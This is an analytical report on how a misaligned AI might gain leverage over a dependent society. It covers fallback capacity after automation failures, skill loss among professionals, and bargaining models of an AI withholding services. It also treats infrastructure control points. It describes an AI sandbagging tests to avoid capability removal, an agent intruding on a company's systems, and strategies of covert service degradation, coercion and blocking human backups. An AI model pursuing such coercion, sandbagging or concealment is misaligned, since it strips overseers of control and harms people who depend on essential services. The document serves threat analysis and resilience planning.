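In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, ran role-playing exercises to test whether people could respond quickly to an urgent loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, monitoring and response in the exercises lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Such exercises are weak evidence, since their designers choose the emergency. IST also cites a real incident, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent entered the company's infrastructure before the company detected and contained it.

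People might also prefer not to notice the danger. Davidson tests his scepticism with a story in which about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who like to be flattered. Their products play down the danger, and users treat anyone who warns of it as an enemy. The companies stop funding research that would make them look bad. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such a large cultural change unlikely.

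Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe with hardly any resistance, as it does in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. In an August 2026 paper, he accepts that both scenarios contain feedback loops, but objects that the loops only ever make matters worse. He argues that the scenarios leave out the conflict and organised resistance that might slow or reverse the process.

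Jedlička supports this with the history of earlier technologies. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on AI. He notes that many workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than their predecessors. He expects politics to divide between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

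People could even respond before the technology they fear arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to transform everything. He compares it to a run on a bank, where customers who wrongly believe that the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. With AI, the belief might instead prevent the outcome, because if enough people expected to lose control, they might restrict AI so tightly that they stayed in control.

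If people resisted AI early enough, they would stop the takeover threshold from falling, or raise it again. Workers would strike while employers still needed them, and voters would demand that power companies keep human crews. But Jedlička gives clearer evidence that people resist than that they win. He says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. A government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger. He also describes how early choices about technology can become very hard to reverse, and how people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, both of which would make dependence last longer.

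Jedlička does not rule out an AI takeover. He says attempts may occur whatever the public thinks, and concedes that a superintelligent system might foresee social upheavals or deliberately cause them. A society divided between loyalists and radicals could be easier to take over than a united one, because a misaligned AI would have human allies and its opponents would already be fighting their neighbours.

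His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, so they will probably come to depend on it at different speeds and in different industries. Kulveit and colleagues describe global and permanent disempowerment, but a hostile AI might instead be able to control one country while another could still run its own farms, power stations and army. The second country could help the first recover. It might also face an AI that had just acquired the first country's factories and weapons, and its chances would then depend on how much of the world's industry was in places that depended on AI.

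## How long people could manage without the automated systems

Anyone who switches off a hostile AI loses the services it was running. How long people could last without them depends on their fallback capacity, which includes stocks of food and fuel, hand-operated equipment, and staff who know how to use it. In the contest model, this capacity makes up much of people's resistance, R. It also determines how much harm a shutdown would do.

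All three positions depend to some extent on how long people could manage without the automated systems. Christiano's argument requires people to have lost so much of that ability that they cannot recover from many failures at once. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on circuit breakers, which are little use in a hospital unless somebody can do the work after the breaker shuts the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win whether or not people have kept their skills. But weaker systems will come first, and people are more likely to shut those down at the first sign of trouble if they can manage without them.

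### Stocks, manual work and repair time

A society gets through the loss of a service if its stocks and manual work last longer than the repair takes. Suppose a city has S days' supply of food when it loses the software that organises deliveries. Staff need d days to get manual deliveries going, and from then on they can meet a share q of the city's normal needs. If d is less than S, the food lasts for:

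d + (S − d)/(1 − q) days

Until manual deliveries begin, the city uses a full day's stock every day. After that, it uses stock only for needs that manual deliveries don't meet. In the following illustration, the city starts with five days' food and engineers take 14 days to restore the software.

| Manual deliveries (all values illustrative) | Food lasts | Enough for a 14-day repair? |
|---|---|---|
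| None | 5 days | No |
| 60% of needs, starting after 3 days | 8 days | No |
| 60% of needs, starting at once | 12.5 days | No |
| 80% of needs, starting after 3 days | 13 days | No |
| 80% of needs, starting at once | 25 days | Yes |

When people lose skills, d gets longer and q gets smaller. Rationing helps as much as better deliveries. If the city cut its consumption to 80% of normal and delivered 60% of normal consumption by hand from the start, its food would also last 25 days. If manual work can meet every need, the stock only has to last until that work begins.

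On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the companies restored power within six hours by sending engineers to work the substations by hand. More than two months later, staff still could not operate the breakers from the control rooms. Without manual switching, customers might have needed enough batteries and generator fuel for two months instead of six hours.

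The attackers had tried to prevent such a recovery. They overwrote the firmware of the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, wiped computers, and scheduled backup power supplies to shut down. They also flooded one company's call centre with calls. Weaknesses in the companies' networks would have let them stay inside undetected for six months or more while they prepared, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). A hostile AI that already ran the network would know at least as much as these attackers did about how its operators planned to cope without it.

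Manual switching worked because the Ukrainian grid's design included manual override, a feature mentioned in the lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026). The attack was also limited. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the national power system as low because it reached a small share of the country's consumers and did not last long. If an attacker opened breakers across a country, the same engineers would have many more substations to visit, and some customers would wait much longer than six hours for power.

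### When manual work covers only part of the loss

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild nearly all of its computer network after the NotPetya malware struck in June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volumes fell by only about 20% during that time. The ships could still sail, and employees took bookings through personal email and messaging accounts. But the rebuilding depended on luck. Maersk found an intact copy of the data that controlled access to its network only in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected a computer before the malware could reach it.

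Change Healthcare, an American company that passes claims from doctors and pharmacies to insurers, disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack in February 2024. Doctors could still treat patients, and some sent their claims on paper or through rival companies, but nobody could handle the normal number of claims by hand. Pharmacy claims had largely resumed about two weeks later, but other services took months. In the meantime, medical practices relied on their savings and on billions of dollars in advances from the company's owner, UnitedHealth Group. In the formula, q was low and this money was the stock.

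Manual work can replace very little of what electricity does. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday on 28 April 2025, and operators had restored almost all of it by early the next morning. They restarted the grid using electricity from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. Hospitals had generators, but trains stopped and many shops could not take cards. The operators recovered in less than a day because they had working controls and neighbours whose grids had not failed. They would have had neither if the same AI had run all the grids and refused to restart them.

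AI caused none of these four failures, all of which hit services that had relied on ordinary software and automatic controls for years. So even a society that barely used AI would have less fallback capacity than the "intact" society in the model, and a hostile AI could exploit this without having been given any work to do. The failures also suggest that people cope best when they can still physically do the work and have lost only the coordination, as happened at the Ukrainian substations and, for the most part, at Maersk.

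### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

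The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the decline, they more likely became less watchful on days when the software was off, which they could probably correct faster than a real loss of knowledge.

AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to a period with or without exposure to AI, and the two periods fell in different seasons. The later patients were somewhat younger, and more of them were men. Detection was still lower after the software arrived when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, the season and the mix of patients as possible explanations. The review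 found no other study with direct evidence of such deskilling.

A later Norwegian trial tested the same question and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no lasting gain or loss.

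The Norwegian result is reassuring, with some reservations. For the experienced doctors, the data are still consistent with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. AI also had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it.

The two results could both be right, because the Polish measure counted adenomas of any size and the Norwegian one left out the smallest polyps. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination, which carry the greatest risk of cancer, stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doctors who had got used to AI might therefore have missed more small growths while still finding the larger ones. That would matter to patients, but a hospital with such doctors could clearly keep running if it had to switch its AI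 off.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off. Even so, the group controlled the aircraft well. When they flew the arrival by hand on basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 occasions, though they missed seven of 48 assigned speeds.

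The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without an error. Six flew the wrong heading on that climb, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the approach. The researchers also made some instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. All 16 noticed that the altimeter was wrong, but 12 followed it anyway until they had strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew so slowly that the stall warning went off.

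Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so the results don't show how much skill the pilots had lost. But an older experiment they describe supports the same pattern. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' ability to handle the controls had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

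If other occupations follow this pattern, people will keep their physical skills longer than their knowledge of how to use them. After ten years of automation, for example, an engineer might still be able to close a breaker but no longer know what order to close breakers in to avoid overloading a line. Staff might never discover this problem if they tested their manual equipment one item at a time.

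### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors and the 747 pilots learned their jobs before they relied on the automation that the researchers took away. People who learn with AI from the beginning may have fewer skills to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The developers with AI did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

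The gap was largest in debugging, the skill people would most need if they had to check or repair an AI's work. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. But these groups were tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so the seven may have been better or more curious programmers.

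The trial measured how well people learned something new in about half an hour. It did not test whether experienced developers forget what they know. It may also understate the effect of newer tools. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using AI agents that do the work without needing a series of questions.

Shen and Tamkin found another sign of dependence while preparing for the trial. In the first pilot study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check recordings of participants' screens.

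Students seem to forget AI-assisted work quickly too. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Two days later, 41% of the students with AI help could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those without. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, and the extra time alone might have helped them remember. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), professional programmers said they have learned fewer programming languages, or learned them more superficially, since they began working with AI. They may be right to spend the time on designing software and directing AI agents instead, as long as the agents remain available and honest.

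A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. Suppose people work for 30 years, equal numbers retire each year, and every newcomer learns to do the job only with AI. After 15 years, half the workforce could not do the job without AI, and after 30 years nobody could. Testing experienced staff during the first few years would not reveal the loss.

### How much fallback capacity remains

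As of late 2026, AI has done little measurable damage to people's ability to run essential services. The clearest losses of skill are among learners, mostly in programming, and the evidence about experienced professionals is mixed. Most workers learned their jobs before AI could do much of the work, and business surveys suggest that most firms could still operate without AI. Software development is the most likely exception, which is worrying because other industries need programmers to repair their systems after an attack.

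It is much harder to say how well people could preserve their ability to manage without automated systems if they tried. Security agencies recommend drills. After malware wiped data on Ukrainian computers, for example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told operators of industrial systems to test their manual controls, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA warns ICS, OT operators in wake of WhisperGate malware attacks*. Such a test can reveal that a valve has rusted shut or that nobody has the key, but it is unclear whether it keeps staff competent.

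Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in regular training did no better in the simulator than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for a new one. They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators. American flying rules already reflect the difference between kinds of skill. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

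Paying attention while the automation works may help as much as practising without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This is only a correlation, and less able pilots may also daydream more. People also find it difficult to keep paying attention to a machine that almost never fails.

Having staff regularly do some of the work by hand may not preserve their skills either. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much regular practice didn't prevent it. Few organisations would run half their operations by hand just to stay prepared.

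The evidence for spare systems is stronger, although it comes from single cases. Manual breakers shortened the Ukrainian blackout from a possible two months to six hours, and one disconnected computer made it much easier for Maersk to rebuild its systems. Both worked because the attackers could not reach them over a network. A company that let AI manage its backups would lose that protection, since a misaligned system could alter the copies for months before anyone needed them.

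## Coercion by withholding essential services

If people can't manage for long without an AI system, it may be able to force concessions by stopping work. It would not have to win a fight, so its capability might matter less than how badly people need the service back. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of pressure between countries since the 1940s.

### Power from being hard to replace

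The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Countries gain from trade, so a country that can interrupt it can threaten to take that gain away from its partners. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". It is strongest when an interruption would hurt the partner much more than the country causing it. One of his examples was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but trade with Bulgaria made up less than 2% of Germany's total.

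Size alone is therefore a poor guide to a country's leverage. The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). Intelligence may also be a poor guide to an AI's leverage. A program that runs a country's water pumps could extract more concessions than a much more capable one that writes novels.

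Hirschman mainly studied pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks, such as those that carry payments and data around the world. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where everybody else already is. Leaving a hub is difficult even when a better service exists, since many users would have to move together. A state with authority over a hub can cut off its opponents, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

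States need suitable laws and institutions to collect information from a network's hubs or to cut others off from them. The United States and its allies can require SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers, to hand over information and to exclude a country's banks. The United States can also get information from the companies that run the internet's hubs, but Farrell and Newman argue that it lacks the domestic institutions to make them shut other states out. An AI that operated a hub wouldn't need legal authority over the operator. It could also use the panopticon effect, monitoring what passes through the hub, to detect plans to do without it. If the purchase orders for a manual backup went through its systems, it could stop the work before the backup was ready.

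Other scholars expect dependence to restrain both sides. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman cite, argued that global networks have several possible hubs and make countries vulnerable to one another. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure. A society that could buy the same AI service from ten independent companies might depend on AI completely and still be hard to blackmail.

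### Deterring and compelling

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from "compellence", which makes an opponent do something. Deterrence is usually easier because the deterring side makes its preparations and then waits, ideally forever, whereas the compelling side has to move first. It often does so by imposing a punishment that continues until the opponent gives in, and it must be able to endure the strain of imposing it for that long.

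Compellence also needs a deadline and a clear demand. The opponent has to believe that the punishment will end if it complies and that a second demand won't follow. Compliance is also embarrassing because it is visible. When Fidel Castro turned off the water supply to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in 1964, the Americans brought in water by ship. Schelling pointed out that if a change in the weather had dried up the supply, they might have left without seeming to submit, but leaving because Castro had cut it off would have been conspicuous surrender.

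An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would only need to deter people from doing it, and might not even have to make a threat. If it ran the power supply to hospitals, anyone who switched it off would also cut their power. Takeover means that people can no longer remove or overrule the AI, and a reliable deterrent would stop them from removing it. To gain new powers, such as command of the army, the AI would have to compel people to grant them, which is harder than deterring them.

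### A bargaining example

Suppose an AI that runs a country's freight stops work until the government grants a demand. For illustration, let each day without freight cause people L = 1 unit of harm, and let granting the demand cause them D = 30 units. If replacing the AI takes T days, refusing causes L × T units of harm.

People refuse when T is 10 days and their loss from refusing is 10, but yield when T is 90 days and the loss is 90. They switch from refusing to yielding at T = D/L, which is 30 days. The AI's capability does not appear in this calculation, though a more capable AI might find ways to lengthen T.

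The strike could also end early because people retake the system or the AI gives up. An AI that lost 2 a day by striking, and valued the concession at 30, would have no reason to continue beyond 15 days. If people know this, they need only compare the demand with their own losses over 15 days. The total loss from refusing is L times the shortest of the three periods.

| Situation (all values illustrative) | Days to replace the system | Days to retake it | Days the AI can hold out | Cost of refusing | Response to a demand costing 30 |
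|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | 10 | 200 | 100 | 10 | Refuse |
| Hard to replace | 90 | 200 | 100 | 90 | Yield |
| Hard to replace, easy to retake | 90 | 5 | 100 | 5 | Refuse |
| Hard to replace, strike costly to the AI | 90 | 200 | 15 | 15 | Refuse |

People may also refuse because yielding invites further demands. If each concession brings a chance r of another demand of the same size, the expected total loss from always yielding is D/(1 − r). With r = 0.5 this is 60, less than the loss of 90 from refusing when the system is hard to replace. With r = 0.8 it is 150, so people do better to refuse the first demand. They could also yield once, quietly build a replacement and refuse the next demand. If the AI noticed, it would have a reason to make its second demand early.

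The daily loss from going without an essential service grows over time rather than staying constant. A city with five days' food suffers much more on the tenth day without deliveries than on the first. If the loss were 0.1 on the first day, 0.2 on the second and so on, people would reach the tipping point after 24 days instead of 30, and their total loss after 90 days would be about 410.

If the daily loss is constant and people start work on a replacement at once, the AI's leverage also shrinks during the strike. After 60 of the 90 days, people need to endure only another 30 to finish the replacement, so from then on they have no reason to give in. The threat is therefore most useful before people have begun to replace the system.

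### Oil, gas and rare earths

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands and cut their total output. They demanded that Israel withdraw from the territory it had occupied in 1967. The price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, although Israel had withdrawn from only a small part of the territory.

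The producers had more success with smaller demands. In November 1973 the European Community and Japan issued statements more favourable to the Arab side, and the producers eased the cuts for them. Issuing a statement was much easier for these governments than going without oil. The producers could also keep up the cuts without losing money, because the higher price more than made up for the oil they did not sell. The embargo was easy to get round, since oil companies could send the United States oil from elsewhere. Afterwards the importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency stocks, which made it harder for anyone to use the same threat again.

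Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland, Bulgaria and others that refused. It then reduced flows through the Nord Stream pipeline to Germany in stages and stopped them around the end of August. Europe's benchmark gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour that month, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis. In September the Kremlin said flows would not fully resume while Western sanctions remained.

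The European Union kept the sanctions and continued to arm Ukraine. It bought liquefied gas from other countries, used about 18% less gas than usual over the following winter, and by 2023 got only about 15% of its gas imports from Russia. Its governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and firms, and a mild winter helped. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, reported a loss of 629 billion roubles for 2023, its first annual loss in more than 20 years. As with oil, the smaller demand was more successful, since several large European buyers had accepted Russia's new payment arrangements.

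China did better with rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and many other products. China makes around 90% of these magnets. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs sharply, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. China announced much wider controls in October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October the two governments agreed to a truce. The United States halved a 20% tariff and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April ones.

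A new rare-earth mine and refinery take years to build, so T was very long. China's demand was also modest. It wanted the United States to relax some trade measures, most of them recent, and American tariffs were hurting China too, so each side had something to offer. China did not ask the United States to give up an ally or change its government. In all three cases, the withholder did best when it asked the victim to give up little. Permanent control of a country is far more to give up, so an AI would need a much stronger threat to get it.

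### How often economic pressure succeeds

Three famous cases are too few to show how often such pressure works. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott reviewed 115 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes, or about 34%. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, about 4% of all the cases. He found that direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott disputed his conclusions, and he defended them in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

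The two counts partly measure different things. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had contributed to a good result, even alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether they could work without force. Pape's question is more useful for judging an AI that controls services but no weapons, and by his count the outlook for such an AI is poor. His definition also excludes trade disputes, in which a country uses economic pressure to get better terms of trade, so he would probably not count China's success with rare earths.

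Pape gives several reasons why targets hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer before they give in to foreigners, and capable governments find substitutes for the goods they have lost. Rulers can also shift the hardship onto their opponents or people without political influence. A conflict with AI might produce something like nationalism, since people who otherwise disagreed could unite against a machine. Rulers could still shift the hardship onto others, but they might also be more willing to grant a demand if the harm fell on somebody else.

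Dependence makes the greatest difference to a society's ability to replace what is withheld. A country under sanctions usually still has its own farmers, engineers and officials, who can reorganise production. In a dependent society, the AI that has stopped work may also be the one that would have organised the substitutes. Sanctions typically make a country poorer over months or years, while a failure of food deliveries becomes dangerous within days. Both differences suggest that an AI's threat could succeed more often than either count implies, but no historical case is similar enough to estimate how much more often.

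### Governments and their technology suppliers

A dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic shows some of what removing an AI supplier involves. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and that talks about wider use broke down two months later. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access, but Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

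On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the supply chain. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The California court ruled against the government, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. In November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

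Each side withheld something the other wanted, and more than eight months after the designation neither had given way. The government could hold out because it had other suppliers. The D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's financial harm from losing the business "relatively contained", in a passage quoted by Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Even with other suppliers, the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems in late September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If one department with other suppliers needs more than half a year to replace a model in an orderly way, T = 90 may be optimistic for a whole society that has to replace a hostile one.

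In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised. The California court, in contrast, called the government's record of justification "slim", so the two courts disagreed on how well founded the government's case was. In the scenario Katsas described, a company could withhold a service through its software without announcing it. A misaligned model could do the same without its developer's knowledge.

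In another dispute, the supplier cut off the customer. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services in September. According to the Guardian, the unit appeared to have already moved the recordings within days of the first report, and it was planning to use Amazon's cloud. Moving data is much easier than resuming work that staff have forgotten how to do, and Amazon was willing to sell the same kind of service.

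### When the withholder is software

Human strikers lose their wages, which limits how long they can hold out. An AI needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, but if it controlled the power grid, it could supply its own data centres while cutting off homes and offices. The strike might then do the AI very little harm, so it could hold out for a long time. But people would see which buildings still had power, and so which ones the AI most needed to protect.

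Software may be easier to replace than human workers. If a scheduling program stopped work, a railway might be able to load last year's version, and T could fall to a few hours if that copy were clean. But it would be hard to know whether the copy was clean, because the program may have had the same aims for years before it stopped work. Another model trained in the same way might share those aims. The AI could also delete route data or change passwords before striking, so that even a loyal replacement couldn't start work quickly.

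An AI has no legal standing, so it couldn't sign an agreement that a court would enforce, as a union can. A government that promised not to retrain it could break that promise the next day. An AI that understood this would demand things people couldn't take back, such as sole control of its servers or permission to run copies in other countries. People would give up much more by granting these demands than by granting an ordinary pay rise. They would also have trouble relying on the AI's promises, since no court could punish it for making a second demand. Even a deal that suited both sides might therefore be hard to reach.

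If no rival can supply the service, T becomes the time needed to build another system or train people to do the work. How often this happens will depend on how concentrated AI infrastructure becomes and on whether competing systems would supply the service or withhold it too.

An open strike would also reveal that the AI was hostile. Countries that still had a choice would probably stop giving work to similar systems, much as oil importers built up stocks after 1973. People might also see the first demand as the start of a takeover and value what they stood to lose at far more than 30. An AI that could count on only one open strike would do better to save it for deterring a shutdown than to use it to win a minor concession.

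### Slow decline instead of a strike

Gradual pressure is less likely than force to provoke a fight. Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because shutting off the water and electricity works as well and gives the tenants no single moment to strike back. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in Italy, against Allied plans, and refused to leave. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew, and they did.

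De Gaulle knew who had stopped the supplies and why. An AI could try to hide its role and its motive by letting its service get slightly worse. Suppose the freight system becomes 5% less efficient, so people lose 0.05 a day, and replacing it would cost 20 in money and disruption. Replacement would be worthwhile only if people expected the decline to last more than 400 days. If they expected it to end sooner, they might reasonably put up with it, particularly if they blamed old lorries or bad weather.

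But people can't give in to a demand they don't know about. A slow decline in service would influence them only if the AI improved the service when they did what it wanted. For example, hospital waiting lists might grow whenever managers restricted the system's access to records and shrink when they restored it. The managers would learn to grant access without being threatened. They might even be right to see a connection, because an honest system would probably also work better with more data.

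In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test together with documents indicating that high scores would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Some of the models deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers had designed the situation to bring out this behaviour, and the models were protecting their abilities, not bargaining for more power. But the experiment shows that an AI can make its performance depend on how it expects people to respond.

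Slow pressure also gives people time to find alternatives. Gazprom cut supplies through Nord Stream over several months, at first blaming a delayed turbine repair. By the time the flow stopped completely, European countries had filled their gas storage to about 80% of capacity. A complete stop at the start of the summer would have left them with much less gas to store. If customers can choose between suppliers, an AI that lets its service decline may also lose the contract and the access that came with it.

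Secretly letting a service get worse is therefore most useful to an AI that has no competitors and wants many small concessions, none of them worth a dispute. Hospital managers who suspected this could give a different company's model the same records under the same restrictions and compare the waiting lists. The comparison would be informative only if the second model was doing its best.

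## Control points in concentrated AI infrastructure

A control point is a facility, supplier, model or update channel whose holder can disable or direct many dependent systems at once. For example, if two AI companies run their models in the same data centre, that data centre is a control point, and a hospital that distrusts one company gains little by switching to the other. If a few control points governed most of the AI in a dependent society, a misaligned system might need to seize only one. How much it would gain depends on how concentrated the infrastructure is and on whether holding the control point lets it direct other systems or only stop them.

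### How concentrated each layer is

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. Its share of AI chips is probably higher, because the 72.5% also covers older and simpler chips. DRAMeXchange reports that demand for AI servers kept TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre production lines fully booked, and Tom's Hardware found that no rival made comparable chips in competitive volume. That may be starting to change. Intel and Samsung both brought more advanced 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

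An AI that seized TSMC's factories would gain little immediate power, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. It could stop people from getting new chips, but they would feel the shortage gradually, over months and years.

Ownership of the installed chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

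The wider cloud market, in which companies rent computers for every purpose, is less concentrated and has changed slowly. Amazon received 28% of business spending on cloud services in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Their combined 63% share was the same as in the third quarter of 2025 and two points higher than in the third quarter of 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Shares of spending measure dependence only roughly, since a hospital may spend less to store its patient records than a film studio spends to store its special effects.

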